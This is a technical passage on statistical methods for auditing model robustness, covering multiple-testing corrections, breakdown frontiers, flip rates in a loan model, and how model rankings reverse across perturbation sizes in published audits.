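According to *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026), researchers may raise the significance level of the individual tests to make up for the low power. But testing each cell at the 10% level allows a 10% chance of a false claim in the worst case, which the auditor can rarely rule out.

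In the French results, accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of model and edit level, but in seven of them the 95% confidence interval for the change included zero. For Gemma-3-12B with light edits, the interval ran from a loss of 0.83 points to a gain of 0.48. The data therefore don't establish that all six models lose accuracy at both levels.

### Claiming that the model fails in some cell

A critic of the loan model might want to show that its flip rate exceeds 25% somewhere on the grid. One successful test out of nine is enough for this claim, so chance has nine opportunities to produce it. If the true rate were exactly 25% in every cell and the cells were independent, at least one test at the 5% level would succeed with probability

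1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, explains that it is valid however the tests are related, because the chance of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the chances for each test. Each of the nine cells is then tested at the 0.56% level. In a cell with 100 borderline cases, showing a flip rate above 25% takes 33 flips without the correction and 37 with it. If the tests are independent, the Šidák correction allows a slightly higher level of 1 − 0.95^(1/9), or 0.57%.

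Holm's method also corrects for nine tests, but is never stricter than Bonferroni. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 5%/9, the next with 5%/8 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. Because the first comparison is the same as Bonferroni's, Holm's method helps most when the auditor wants to identify all the failing cells, rather than only whether any cell fails.

Both methods are stricter than necessary when results tend to rise and fall together, as they do in cells that share applicants. Hemerik recommends resampling methods, such as maxT, for such cases. In a bootstrap version, for each new sample, the auditor measures how many standard errors each cell's rate lies above its original estimate and records the largest of the nine values. The 95th percentile of these maxima becomes the threshold for all the cells. It would be about 2.5 standard errors if the nine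 cells were independent and about 1.6 if they always moved together.

Yu and colleagues applied Holm's correction to 48 comparisons across six models, two edit levels and four performance measures. Five of the 12 accuracy losses had individual 95% intervals that excluded zero, but only two, both with heavy edits, remained significant after the correction. Yang and colleagues reanalysed a medical data set with paraphrases as the baseline and found significant effects in 5 of 120 tests. Without correction, chance alone would produce about 6 at the 5% level.

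A claim about one cell that the auditor named in advance does not need a correction for multiple testing. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that this holds even if a researcher makes millions of such separate claims from the same data. The auditor can therefore still test the main cell at the 5% level, however large the grid is.

Many cells will support neither claim. With 100 borderline cases, 18 to 32 flips are consistent with a true rate above or below 25%, even before a correction. The loan model's 22 flips in the main cell fall in this range, so that result is inconclusive.

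### The breakdown frontier

The auditor can report where on the grid the verdict changes, rather than giving one verdict for the whole grid. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2019) develops a method of this kind for economics. It starts from a conclusion, rather than from assumptions as economists normally do, and works out how far the assumptions can be relaxed before the data no longer support that conclusion.

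They illustrate the method with data on child soldiers in northern Uganda. The steps are:

1. Choose the quantity of interest. In this example, it is the share of people whose later wages would be higher with child soldiering than without it.
2. State the baseline assumptions. One is that it was effectively random who became a soldier. The other is that soldiering doesn't change anyone's rank in the wage distribution.
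3. Define a scale for relaxing each assumption, from fully imposed to dropped.
4. For each combination of relaxations, calculate the range of values that the data allow.
5. Pick a conclusion, such as "at least half benefit", and mark the combinations for which the whole range agrees with it.
6. Estimate the boundary of that region and its sampling error.

The marked area is the robust region, and its boundary is the breakdown frontier. Beyond the frontier, the conclusion may still be true, but the evidence is inconclusive. A stronger conclusion, such as "at least three quarters benefit", has a smaller robust region. In the Ugandan data, sufficiently weak conclusions still held when Masten and Poirier relaxed both assumptions together. Some stronger conclusions were fairly robust to changes in wage rank but not necessarily to non-random recruitment.

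The frontier is estimated from a sample, so Masten and Poirier add a confidence band, on the inner side only. In about 95% of samples, the conclusion truly holds at every point inside this band. An outer band would be of little use because the aim is to find settings where the conclusion is safe. In *Stochastic Frontier Meets Breakdown Frontier*, Acerenza and Rosas (2026) apply the method to estimates of firms' efficiency. They stress that the frontier summarises how robust a conclusion is and does not identify one correct pair of settings.

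### A frontier for the loan model

For a flip audit, the conclusion could be that the band flip rate is below 25%. With normal shifts and evenly spread cases, this holds whenever τ is more than about 1.47σ, so the frontier is a straight line through the origin. In the earlier nine-cell table, where σ was 0.025, 0.05 and 0.10, three cells pass. The old loan model's shifts are smaller, with σ of 0.015, 0.03 and 0.06 for the three income errors, so six of its nine cells pass by the same formula. A pass mark of 15% moves the line to 2.65σ, and a pass mark of 35% moves it to 0.79σ.

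With stored scores, the auditor can find the frontier without assuming normal shifts. For each perturbation size, this means widening the band in small steps and noting where the flip rate falls below 25% and stays there. Suppose the old loan model's 1,000 applications behave exactly as the formula predicts:

| Largest income error | σ | Flip rate falls below 25% at | Rate is significantly below 25% at |
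|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | τ = 0.022 | τ = 0.036 |
| 2% | 0.03 | τ = 0.044 | τ = 0.063 |
| 4% | 0.06 | τ = 0.088 | τ = 0.115 |

The last column gives the one-sided limit, which is at a wider band than the estimated frontier because the passing region is on that side. The main cell, with τ = 0.05 and errors of up to 2%, lies between the frontier and this limit. Each limit has its own 5% error rate, so limits that hold at all three sizes together must be slightly stricter. The auditor can calculate these with the maxT method.

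### Why the passing region can have gaps

The comparison with economics does not fully hold for random perturbations. In *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models*, Masten and Poirier (2020) require the relaxations to be nested, so that a larger value always means a weaker assumption. A conclusion that holds under a large relaxation must then hold under every smaller one. Worst-case perturbations meet this condition. Random perturbations usually produce the same pattern, but are not guaranteed to.

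Widening the band doesn't weaken an assumption at all. It adds other applicants to the average, and they may flip more or less often than the ones already there. Suppose the loan model is a decision tree that treats incomes above and below $40,000 very differently, and many applicants with scores between 0.52 and 0.54 earn just over $40,000. The results might be:

| τ | Applications | Flips | Band flip rate | Below 25%? |
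|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 40 | 8 | 20% | yes |
| 0.04 | 80 | 28 | 35% | no |
| 0.08 | 160 | 32 | 20% | yes |

The model passes, fails and passes again as the band widens. A frontier drawn from the first and last rows would miss the applicants with the least stable decisions. When this happens, the auditor should show the individual cells instead of a single line.

A claim that caps the number of flips starting within τ of the cutoff avoids gaps along the τ axis. That number cannot fall as τ grows, so the widths that pass always form a single interval. The old loan model meets the claim "at most 20 of the 1,000 applications are in the band and flip" at τ = 0.025, with 17 flips, and fails it at every width from 0.05 upwards, with 22 or more. Unlike the earlier claim, this one is easier to meet with a narrow band than with a wide one.

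### Reading the pattern of results

If the pass and fail regions meet along a smooth line, the results fit the simple account of margins and shifts. The auditor can check this more closely when both settings double at each step. The nine cells then have only five different ratios of τ to σ, and cells with the same ratio should have similar flip rates. Clear differences between them mean that the score shifts don't grow in proportion to the perturbation or that the cases are unevenly spread around the cutoff.

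A single failing cell surrounded by passes is often due to chance, especially in a narrow band. With 50 borderline cases and a true flip rate of 20%, the observed rate reaches 25% or more about 19% of the time. The auditor can first try slightly different values of τ, which requires no new runs, and then repeat the perturbation with fresh random draws. If the failure persists, it may come from a cluster of similar cases, like the applicants who earn just over $40,000. The quickest way to check is to read the cases that flipped.

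If every model has a flip rate close to 0% at one perturbation size, the perturbation may be too weak to distinguish the models, or it may never have reached them, for example because a spelling checker corrected the typing errors first. Comparing the stored inputs with the originals will catch the second problem. Rates near 100% usually mean the perturbation has destroyed the information the models need. They can also mean the scores are all moving in one direction, since symmetric shifts between two options flip at most half of the decisions.

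Finally, a flip rate that stays the same as the perturbation grows may come from numerical noise. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) tested whether later parts of a text could affect a model's processing of earlier parts, which should be impossible in the models it examined. Three models showed tiny effects, which were about equal at small perturbation sizes. As the perturbation grew, the effect in one model, Zamba2, grew with it, but in the other two it varied by a factor of only 1.3 and showed no upward trend, so the paper rejected those two effects as numerical artefacts. Repeating the same input would not have exposed the artefacts, because both models gave identical results every time.

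## When a comparison between models reverses

When a bank chooses between two models, which one is more stable can depend on the perturbation size. A robustness curve plots a model's robust error against perturbation size, and the ranking of two models reverses wherever their curves cross.

### Why the curves cross

A robustness curve shows, for each perturbation size ε, the share of cases that the model already gets wrong or that have a misclassified input within distance ε. It is therefore the cumulative distribution of the distances at which cases fail. The curve starts at the model's ordinary error rate, because a perturbation of size zero changes nothing, and rises as larger perturbations reach cases farther from the decision boundary.

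Suppose one loan model misclassifies 15% of applicants, and its robust error rises by 1 percentage point for every 1% of income error. A second model misclassifies 17%, but its robust error rises half as fast.

| Largest income error | 0% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error, first model | 15% | 17% | 19% | 21% |
| Robust error, second model | 17% | 18% | 19% | 20% |

The curves cross at 4%, which is the gap in ordinary error (2 points) divided by the difference in slopes (0.5).

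Robust-error curves that bend can cross even if both models have the same error on unperturbed data. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) gives an example with two classifiers that make no mistakes on unperturbed data. Half of the cases lie within ε of classifier A's smooth boundary, and the other half lie more than 2ε away. Classifier B has a wavy boundary, and every case lies between ε and 2ε from it. A's robust error is 50% at perturbation sizes ε and 2ε, while B's rises from 0% at ε to 100% at 2ε. Reporting only one size can therefore make either classifier look far better.

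### Five training methods on CIFAR-10

Risse and colleagues found the same problem in published image classifiers. They compared five small networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs, each trained in a different way. Adversarial training uses perturbed training images. KW training minimises a provable upper limit on the loss that a perturbation can cause. The two MMR methods push the decision boundary away from the training images, one in combination with adversarial training and the other for several distance measures at once. These are the robust errors for ℓ∞ perturbations:

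| Training method | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| MMR with adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| KW | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| MMR-UNIV | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Standard training | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation size of 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. KW ranks third at 1/255 and first at both 4/255 and 8/255.

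Sampling error can't explain the reversal between adversarial training and KW. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of a difference is at most 0.7 percentage points, and the gap goes from 5 points in favour of adversarial training to 11 and then 19 points against it. The 1-point gaps in the table are less certain. The table has only one network per method, so its ranking of these networks is more reliable than its ranking of the methods. The errors were measured by searching for harmful perturbations, which can miss some, so the true errors may be higher, by different amounts for different networks.

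### Any pattern of reversals is possible

Risse and colleagues also prove that a ranking can reverse any number of times. For any two finite lists of perturbation sizes with no size in common, one can find a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower robust error at every size on the first list, and the other has the lower robust error at every size on the second.

The proof places cases on a line so that the better model alternates as the perturbation size increases. Seven cases are enough to make model A better at sizes 1 and 3 and model B better at sizes 2 and 4. Four "refuse" cases lie to the left of A's cutoff at −10, two of them 1.5 away and two 3.5 away. Three "approve" cases lie to the right of B's cutoff at +10, one of them 0.5 away and two 2.5 away. Both models classify all seven cases correctly before perturbation. Every case is more than 20 away from the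 other model's cutoff, so perturbations of these sizes can't push it across that cutoff.

| Perturbation size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases A gets wrong | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Cases B gets wrong | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Adding more cases at suitable distances extends the pattern indefinitely. The theorem allows contrived data, so we can't infer from it how often real curves cross. But it does mean that results at a few perturbation sizes alone can't determine the ranking at untested sizes.

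### Customary sizes

Researchers usually test CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with perturbations of 0.1 or 0.3 of the full brightness range. Risse and colleagues found no stated reasons for these values. They checked 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three large conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results for a single size, five for a few sizes, and five for a wide range. Three of the last five analysed randomized smoothing, a method that already produces a guaranteed safe distance for each case.

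The same perturbation size can be modest for one data set and extreme for another. The smallest ℓ∞ distance that Risse and colleagues found between two images of different classes was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. Accuracy and robustness must conflict once perturbations reach half this distance, not the full distance as they argue, because either image can then be changed into the one midway between them, and any label for that image is wrong for one of the two. For the traffic signs, this limit is about 0.035, or 9/255, so the 0.3 customary for MNIST would be far too large, and even 8/255 is close to the limit.

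Networks can also be trained to withstand a customary perturbation size. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks trained with MMR to withstand perturbations of up to 0.1. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, the slope of the curve changed at about 0.1, possibly because training had moved the boundary just far enough for many images to pass at that size. Such a network would do well in a test at 0.1 but could do much worse at 0.12. Risse and colleagues treat the change in slope only as a possible sign of overfitting.

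Some papers still test only one perturbation size. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) runs its size-limited attacks only at 8/255 and acknowledges that it has no evidence that its ordering of attack families would hold at a different size. Testing a second size can also support the original conclusions. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 for its main experiments and repeats the training at 8/255. Individual accuracies change, but the main trends stay the same.

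### How much rankings move in practice

The broadest recent evidence comes from Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They ranked 20 robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, at ten perturbation sizes. Under the ℓ2 distance, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places, and under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two.

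Changes in rank somewhat exaggerate the instability, because models with nearly equal scores swap places easily. At 8/255, the three best CIFAR-10 models still classified 67.8%, 67.8% and 66.5% of all images correctly. With 1,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the data don't establish an order among the three. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose ℓ∞ curves crossed beyond the customary size, which suggests most of the ℓ∞ reordering happens at smaller sizes.

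Some reversals are large, though. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5, a model trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations classified 71.1% of images correctly, against 58.9% for a model trained on three kinds of perturbation together. At larger sizes, the second model did better.

The kind of perturbation can reverse a ranking too. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Brittlebench* that a single change that preserved a question's meaning altered the ranking of language models in 63% of cases. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful padding with characters such as spaces or quotation marks lowered accuracy by an average of 1.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8% for GPT-5. The most harmful paraphrases lowered it by 0.4% and 5.7%, respectively. GPT-5 was therefore more stable than Claude Opus 4.5 under padding but less stable under paraphrasing. Romanou and colleagues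 ran each test once and can't separate the effect of wording from random variation in the answers, so chance may account for some of the 63%.

### A stronger search at the same size

A ranking can reverse even if ε stays fixed, because a longer search finds more harmful perturbations. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 pretrained image networks, each with a simple classifier on top. The "budget" is the number of search steps. After 10 steps, ConvNeXt-Tiny kept 48.4% of its originally correct predictions and ResNet-18 kept 39.8%. After 100 steps, ConvNeXt-Tiny kept 22.1% and ResNet-18 kept 38.1%, so the 10-step test ranked first the network that was less robust to the longer search.

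The share of predictions that survived 10 steps didn't help predict which networks would lose most after 200. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.006. Huang and colleagues therefore used the same short test to calculate drift, which is the extra fall in the margin from searching for 10 steps instead of one, divided by the fall that a straight-line approximation predicts. Its rank correlation with the later loss was 0.811. If the researchers could run long tests on only 11 networks, choosing those with the largest drift would find 11 of the 17 networks that lost at least 20 points, while choosing those with the best 10-step results would find five.

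### Why scores near the floor say little

Huang and colleagues repeated the test at five ℓ∞ sizes, this time comparing 10 steps with 100:

| Size | Median kept after 10 steps | Median kept after 100 steps | Median loss | Correlation of drift with loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 66.7% | 56.1% | 6.8 points | 0.84 |
| 0.375/255 | 48.7% | 33.9% | 9.8 points | 0.82 |
| 0.5/255 | 33.4% | 17.8% | 10.7 points | 0.70 |
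| 0.75/255 | 15.1% | 4.7% | 6.4 points | 0.45 |
| 1/255 | 6.2% | 1.3% | 3.8 points | 0.39 |

The last column shows how well drift predicts the loss from a longer search. It does not compare rankings at different perturbation sizes.

Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to a floor effect. A network that has kept only 6% of its predictions can't lose more than 6 points, however fragile it is. At 1/255, at least half of the networks are in this position, so their losses fall within a narrow range where sampling error matters more. Changes in drift itself may also explain part of the decline. As the ℓ∞ size grew from 0.375/255 to 1/255, the correlation between the networks' drift rankings under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 fell from 0.97 to 0.62. Drift has no such floor, because a margin can keep falling after the decision has flipped.

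The floor affects ordinary rankings in the same way. With 1,000 separate test images per model, a difference between 50% and 40% is about 4.5 standard errors, but a difference between 2% and 1% is only about 1.8, even though the first model keeps twice as many predictions as the second. Very small perturbations cause a similar problem, because nearly every correct prediction stays correct and the ranking reproduces the models' ordinary accuracy.

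Low initial accuracy can also make a model look stable. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, added typing errors and other noise to general-knowledge questions. LLaDA's accuracy fell from 18.5% to 12.8%, and LLaMA-3's fell from 54.5% to 32.3%. LLaDA lost fewer percentage points and had a smaller average relative loss (32% compared with 41%), but LLaMA-3 answered two and a half times as many of the noisy questions correctly. Yadav and colleagues advise reading the relative loss together with the accuracy under noise.

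When large perturbations make every model fail, an auditor can test smaller ones to separate the models, but the sizes that separate them best may not be the ones that occur in use. If every model fails at a realistic size, that is the main finding, regardless of which model does best at a tenth of that size.

Another option is to use a measure that still varies between models when their worst-case accuracy is zero. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every image. Worst-case accuracy would still be zero, as it would be with no defence. They therefore search only a random part of the permitted perturbations and measure how large that part must be before it contains a harmful one. This measure could distinguish partly effective defences from useless ones, and most of the supposedly broken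 defences they tested were useless.

### Dominance over a stated range

When curves cross, the auditor can still claim that one model has lower robust error throughout a stated range. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) uses "local dominance" for a similar claim about other performance curves, and "global dominance" when one curve is better everywhere.

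A few measurements can sometimes show that one model is better across a whole range of perturbation sizes, because worst-case error never falls as ε grows. In the CIFAR-10 table, KW has an error of 0.57 at 4/255, while standard training already has 0.60 at 1/255, so KW must be better at every size between them. KW's error of 0.73 at 8/255 is also below standard training's 0.99 at 4/255, which extends KW's lead to 8/255. The same argument fails for KW against adversarial training between 4/255 and 8/255, because KW's 0.73 at 8/255 is higher than adversarial training's 0.68 at 4/255. KW is better at both ends of that range, but the two error curves could still cross twice in between.

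Searching for the smallest harmful perturbation of each image gives the whole curve of retained accuracy against perturbation size. Scionis and colleagues use such searches to save computation. If a short search already puts a new model's curve below an established model's curve from a full search, a longer search can only lower the new model's curve further. One of their models could be rejected with a third of the full computation. The conclusion applies only to that set of searches, since a new kind of attack might still lower the established model's curve.

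An auditor who claims that one model dominates another can choose the range after seeing the curves and leave out the part where the favoured model loses. Trimming the range can still be legitimate. Floor and ceiling effects in a robustness test are strongest at the ends, and *ODC and ROC curves, comparison curves, and stochastic dominance* (2024) favours cutting a little off each end for a related kind of comparison. But the auditor should set the limits in advance, based on the expected use.

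### A crossing point with its uncertainty

The auditor can instead report the perturbation size at which the ranking changes. Linear interpolation between the measurements at 1/255 and 4/255 suggests that adversarial training and KW switch places at about 1.9/255. Someone who expects smaller perturbations would prefer adversarial training.

The standard error of a crossing is roughly the standard error of the difference between the curves, divided by the difference in their slopes. Here that is 0.7 points divided by 5.3 points per 1/255, or about 0.13/255. Assuming a straight line adds more uncertainty than this. Without that assumption, the auditor knows only that the curves cross somewhere between 1/255 and 4/255. With measurements at more perturbation sizes, the auditor can bootstrap the crossing.

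When two curves meet at a shallow angle, their crossing point may be too uncertain to use. If the standard error of the difference in retained accuracy is 2 points and the slopes differ by 1 point per 1/255, the 95% interval for the crossing extends about 4/255 in each direction. Some resamples may contain several crossings or none. The crossing also moves if a different set of attacks lowers the two models' accuracy by unequal amounts. At the usual ℓ2 perturbation size for ImageNet, replacing a standard set of attacks with the set built by Scionis and colleagues lowered one model's retained accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%, and another's from 27.5% to 25.6%.

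### An average under stated weights

Averaging the errors over perturbation sizes always produces a ranking, but the ranking can depend on the weights. Adversarial training beats KW on a weighted average of the errors at 1/255 and 4/255 only if 1/255 gets more than 69% of the weight. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), which works through a similar reversal with invented figures, notes that using the same weights for both systems cannot reverse a ranking if one system is better in every category. It also says that the permitted weights must be justified before anyone sees the results.

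If the auditor allows a range of weights, both models must use the same weight in each comparison. If 1/255 gets between 50% and 80% of the weight, the error of adversarial training minus that of KW ranges from +3 to −1.8 points. Calculating each model's range separately and subtracting the extremes would give +7.2 to −6 points, because that method compares the models under different weights.

Scionis and colleagues propose an index that doesn't need a reference size. It divides the area under a model's curve of retained accuracy by the area for a hypothetical model that matches the best tested model on every image. The area under a model's curve equals the average size of the smallest harmful perturbation, because each image counts toward retained accuracy until the perturbation reaches that size. Images that the model gets wrong from the start count as zero. The divisor is the same for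 all models, so the index ranks them by this average. The index still involves a choice of weights, since it weights every size equally up to the largest that any model survives on any image. The model trained on three kinds of perturbation scores 60.4 on this index and the ℓ∞ model scores 59.5, although the ℓ∞ model leads by 12 points at the customary size.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that an average distance can be badly misleading. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The method guarantees that answer within a certain distance of the image, and this distance grows with the agreement among the copies, very fast as agreement approaches 100%. Raising agreement from 99% to 99.9% adds as much distance as raising it from nothing to 76%, so a method can improve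 its average by concentrating on easy images and neglecting hard ones.

In their example, with two equally common classes, a trivial classifier always gives the same answer, and a useful one is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. The average guaranteed distance depends on the number of copies:

| Noisy copies per image | Trivial classifier | Useful classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
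| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking reverses twice, although neither classifier changes. Sun and colleagues also reviewed ten papers that customised their models and claimed the best results so far. Seven based that claim only on this average, without an improvement at every distance.

For random perturbations, the natural weight for each size is how often it occurs in use, and the weighted flip rate is then the rate the bank should expect. An attacker chooses the size, so no such frequencies exist. Because the attacker gains most from the largest perturbation available, the comparison at that size matters more than any average.

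## Published audits whose verdicts moved with their settings

Several published audits include enough detail to trace a verdict to a setting. In one, the same clinical model passes or fails depending on the pass mark.

### A simulated hospital model

Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients, trained boosted decision trees on 8,000 of them to predict an adverse clinical event, and tested the model on the other 2,000. They perturbed the test data in four ways. Two added random noise of different sizes, to imitate differences between laboratories, and the other two multiplied every age by 1.05 or 1.06, to imitate a change of units or rounding. On average the perturbations flipped 6.4% of decisions, which is above the default limit of 5%, so the model failed.

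This result depended heavily on the mix of perturbations. The larger noise flipped 10.1% of decisions, while the milder age change flipped only 2.5%. Both noise tests flipped more than 5% of decisions, and both age tests flipped less. The overall average was 6.4%, so the noise tests must have averaged about 9% or more and the age tests less than 4%. An auditor who used only the age changes would probably have passed the model. Adding five more perturbations as mild as the milder age change would have lowered the average to 4.2%.

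Bellibatlu and colleagues disclose that their result depends on the audit's settings. They describe the noise as a baseline rather than a finished clinical test, and advise hospitals to try the changes they expect in practice, such as a new version of the diagnosis codes. They also note that their 95% confidence interval, from 5.8% to 7.0%, reflects only the sampling of patients, not the choice of perturbations.

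### The pass mark as a third setting

Under the RISED rule, a model passes if its entire confidence interval is below the pass mark, fails if the entire interval is above it, and gets an inconclusive verdict if the mark lies inside the interval. When Bellibatlu and colleagues varied the pass mark, the simulated hospital model failed at marks from 2.5% to 5% and passed at 7.5% and 10%. Any mark between 5.8% and 7.0% would have given an inconclusive verdict.

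The pass mark is therefore a third setting, alongside τ and ε. Changing it can't reverse the order of two models' flip rates, but it does change how many models fail. Bellibatlu and colleagues trained two other kinds of model on the same patients, and all three were almost equally good at ranking patients by risk. These are the verdicts from the estimates alone, ignoring their confidence intervals:

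| Model | Average flip rate | Pass mark 2.5% | Pass mark 5% | Pass mark 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 6.4% | fail | fail | pass |
| Logistic regression | 2.7% | fail | pass | pass |
| Random forest | 1.9% | pass | pass | pass |

The 5% default is openly a convention, a common tolerance for decision errors in tests of clinical prediction models.

Whether a verdict is inconclusive depends on the size of the test set as well as on the model. The average flip rate was 7.8% for a set of real heart patients, higher than for the simulated patients. But the test set had only 61 people, and the interval of 4.1% to 12.3% included the 5% mark, so the verdict was inconclusive instead of a fail. Bellibatlu and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference of 1 percentage point from that mark takes about 1,500 patients. They treat an inconclusive verdict as a reason to collect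 more data. If a hospital let developers deploy a model after such a verdict, they would have an incentive to test on fewer patients.

The p-values in the paper's appendix do not fit the rule. For the flip rate, the stated null hypothesis is a rate of at least 5%, so a small p-value should support a pass, but the appendix gives a p-value below 0.001 and a verdict of "fail". The confidence intervals are a better guide to these results.

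### How far the cutoff may move

Bellibatlu and colleagues also tested how many patients change class when the cutoff moves away from 0.5. Moving it by 0.05 reclassified 2.0% of patients in one direction and 1.6% in the other, together the 3.6% who scored within 0.05 of 0.5. Lowering it to 0.10 reclassified 19.9%. The framework compares the largest share of patients reclassified at any cutoff from 0.10 to 0.90 with a pass mark of 10%, so the model failed.

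This verdict depended on the range of cutoffs. The number of reclassified patients can only grow as the cutoff moves farther from its original value, so the largest figure comes from one end of the range. More than 10% of patients changed class only at cutoffs of 0.25 or lower and 0.80 or higher. Over the range from 0.30 to 0.70, which Bellibatlu and colleagues call clinically realistic, the estimate would have met the pass mark. The model failed at every pass mark from 5% to 15%, so changing the mark had less effect. The paper reports the small changes at nearby cutoffs along with the large ones, so readers can see that the failure comes from distant cutoffs.

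The result for a US national health survey was much closer. A model that predicted diabetes for 820 people reclassified at most 9.8% of them over the full range (interval 7.8% to 11.6%), so the verdict was inconclusive. Its inputs included a blood test of long-term sugar levels, which separated most people clearly and left few scores in the middle. Input perturbations flipped 2.7% of its decisions on average, which was a clear pass at 5%.

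### Claims that compression does no harm

The pass mark for a comparison between two models is usually a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as negligible. Developers who compress a language model often claim that the loss of accuracy is negligible. Singh (2026) audited 17 such claims in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*. One was ineligible because the quotation on record did not appear in its source. None of the other 16 stated a tolerance in advance, and 5 could not be assessed, mostly because they left out necessary numbers.

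For the remaining 11, Singh set a tolerance of 2 percentage points and calculated how many test questions would be needed to establish equivalence:

questions needed = 6.18 × d / m²,

where m is the tolerance and d is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. Only one claim fell short. It came from the paper that introduced GPTQ, a method for compressing weights to 4 bits, and rested on 1,838 questions. With d = 0.13, the verdict depends on the tolerance:

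| Tolerance | Questions needed | Are 1,838 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8,038 | no |
| 2 points | 2,010 | no |
| 3 points | 894 | yes |

The other ten claims had enough questions at all three tolerances. Singh reports that the GPTQ verdict also depends on d. No source released question-by-question results for the tasks behind its claim, so Singh estimated d from public records of other compressed models. At a tolerance of 2 points, 1,838 questions would be enough if d were below 0.119, as it was in 345 of the 792 comparisons behind the estimate. Singh therefore treats the shortfall as uncertain and describes none of the claims as false.

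The formula is also too lenient. When the two models are truly equal, it gives only a 60% chance of showing equivalence, although Singh presents it as giving 80%. Showing equivalence takes two successful tests, one to rule out a loss larger than the tolerance and one to rule out a gain larger than it. The formula gives each test an 80% chance of success, so each fails 20% of the time. The two can't both fail at once here, so one or the other fails 40% of the time. Raising the chance of showing equivalence to 80% would take about 2,780 questions at a tolerance of 2 points. The GPTQ paper would still be the only one with too few questions, but its verdict would change at a tolerance of about 2.5 points instead of 2.1.

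### What Singh withdrew

Singh first used a 2-point tolerance and found that 1 of 12 claims had too few questions. The count rose to 5 when Singh instead set each source's tolerance to the largest accuracy difference that source had measured. It fell to 4 when Singh removed a claim about image captions, which have graded scores rather than right and wrong answers. Ten days later, Singh withdrew that figure and returned to the 2-point tolerance, which gave 1 of 11.

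A developer who reports a measured difference of 0.15 points has not promised that the true difference is that small. Using that measured difference as the tolerance, m, makes the test extremely strict, because the number of questions needed grows with 1/m². A tolerance of 0.15 points requires 178 times as many questions as one of 2 points. Singh withdrew both the count and the statement that the evaluations were between 2.0 and 12.9 times too small.

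Singh had registered the analysis plan in advance, but the plan allowed this mistake. It set the 2-point tolerance and added that the audit would also use a claim's own tolerance "when it states one". No claim included a tolerance, so the extra clause should never have applied. The paper describes each change and the order in which the results appeared.

Two other settings affected the results of Singh's own experiments. Changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text raised one model's score on school mathematics problems from 23.2% to 56.6%. Singh also compared GPTQ with another compression method, AWQ. Both use a sample of text to decide how to compress the weights. Across five such samples, the accuracy ranking of the two methods changed at least once in 5 of 8 combinations of model and benchmark.

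### Did an update make a model fairer?

Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, studied audits that test whether updating a model reduced the difference in its error rates between two groups. Suppose an old loan model approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 70% in the other, and the updated model approves 78% and 72%. The gap falls from 10 points to 6, a change of −4. Ceross and Zhu average such changes over ten reporting periods and compare the 95% confidence interval with a tolerance, mainly 0.5 points. The verdict is a reduction if the whole interval is below −0.5, an increase if it is all above +0.5, a negligible change if it lies within ±0.5, and inconclusive otherwise.

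The verdict also depended on the method used to calculate the interval. The percentile method takes the middle 95% of the estimates from bootstrap samples. The basic method reflects those limits around the original estimate, which keeps the width the same but can move the interval. In one simulated audit, the estimate was −1.90 and the percentile interval ran from −3.20 to +1.59, which is inconclusive. The basic interval ran from −5.40 to −0.60 and indicated a reduction, although the true change was an increase of 2.12 points.

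Ceross and Zhu chose that audit to illustrate an error, and even its basic verdict was not secure. With five million bootstrap samples instead of 10,000, the upper limit moved to −0.502, too close to −0.5 to say on which side it would settle. But the same pattern appeared across 2,000 simulated audits of true-positive rates:

| | Percentile intervals | Basic intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the true change | 92.2% | 84.6% |
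| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Incorrect conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive | 1,919 | 1,581 |

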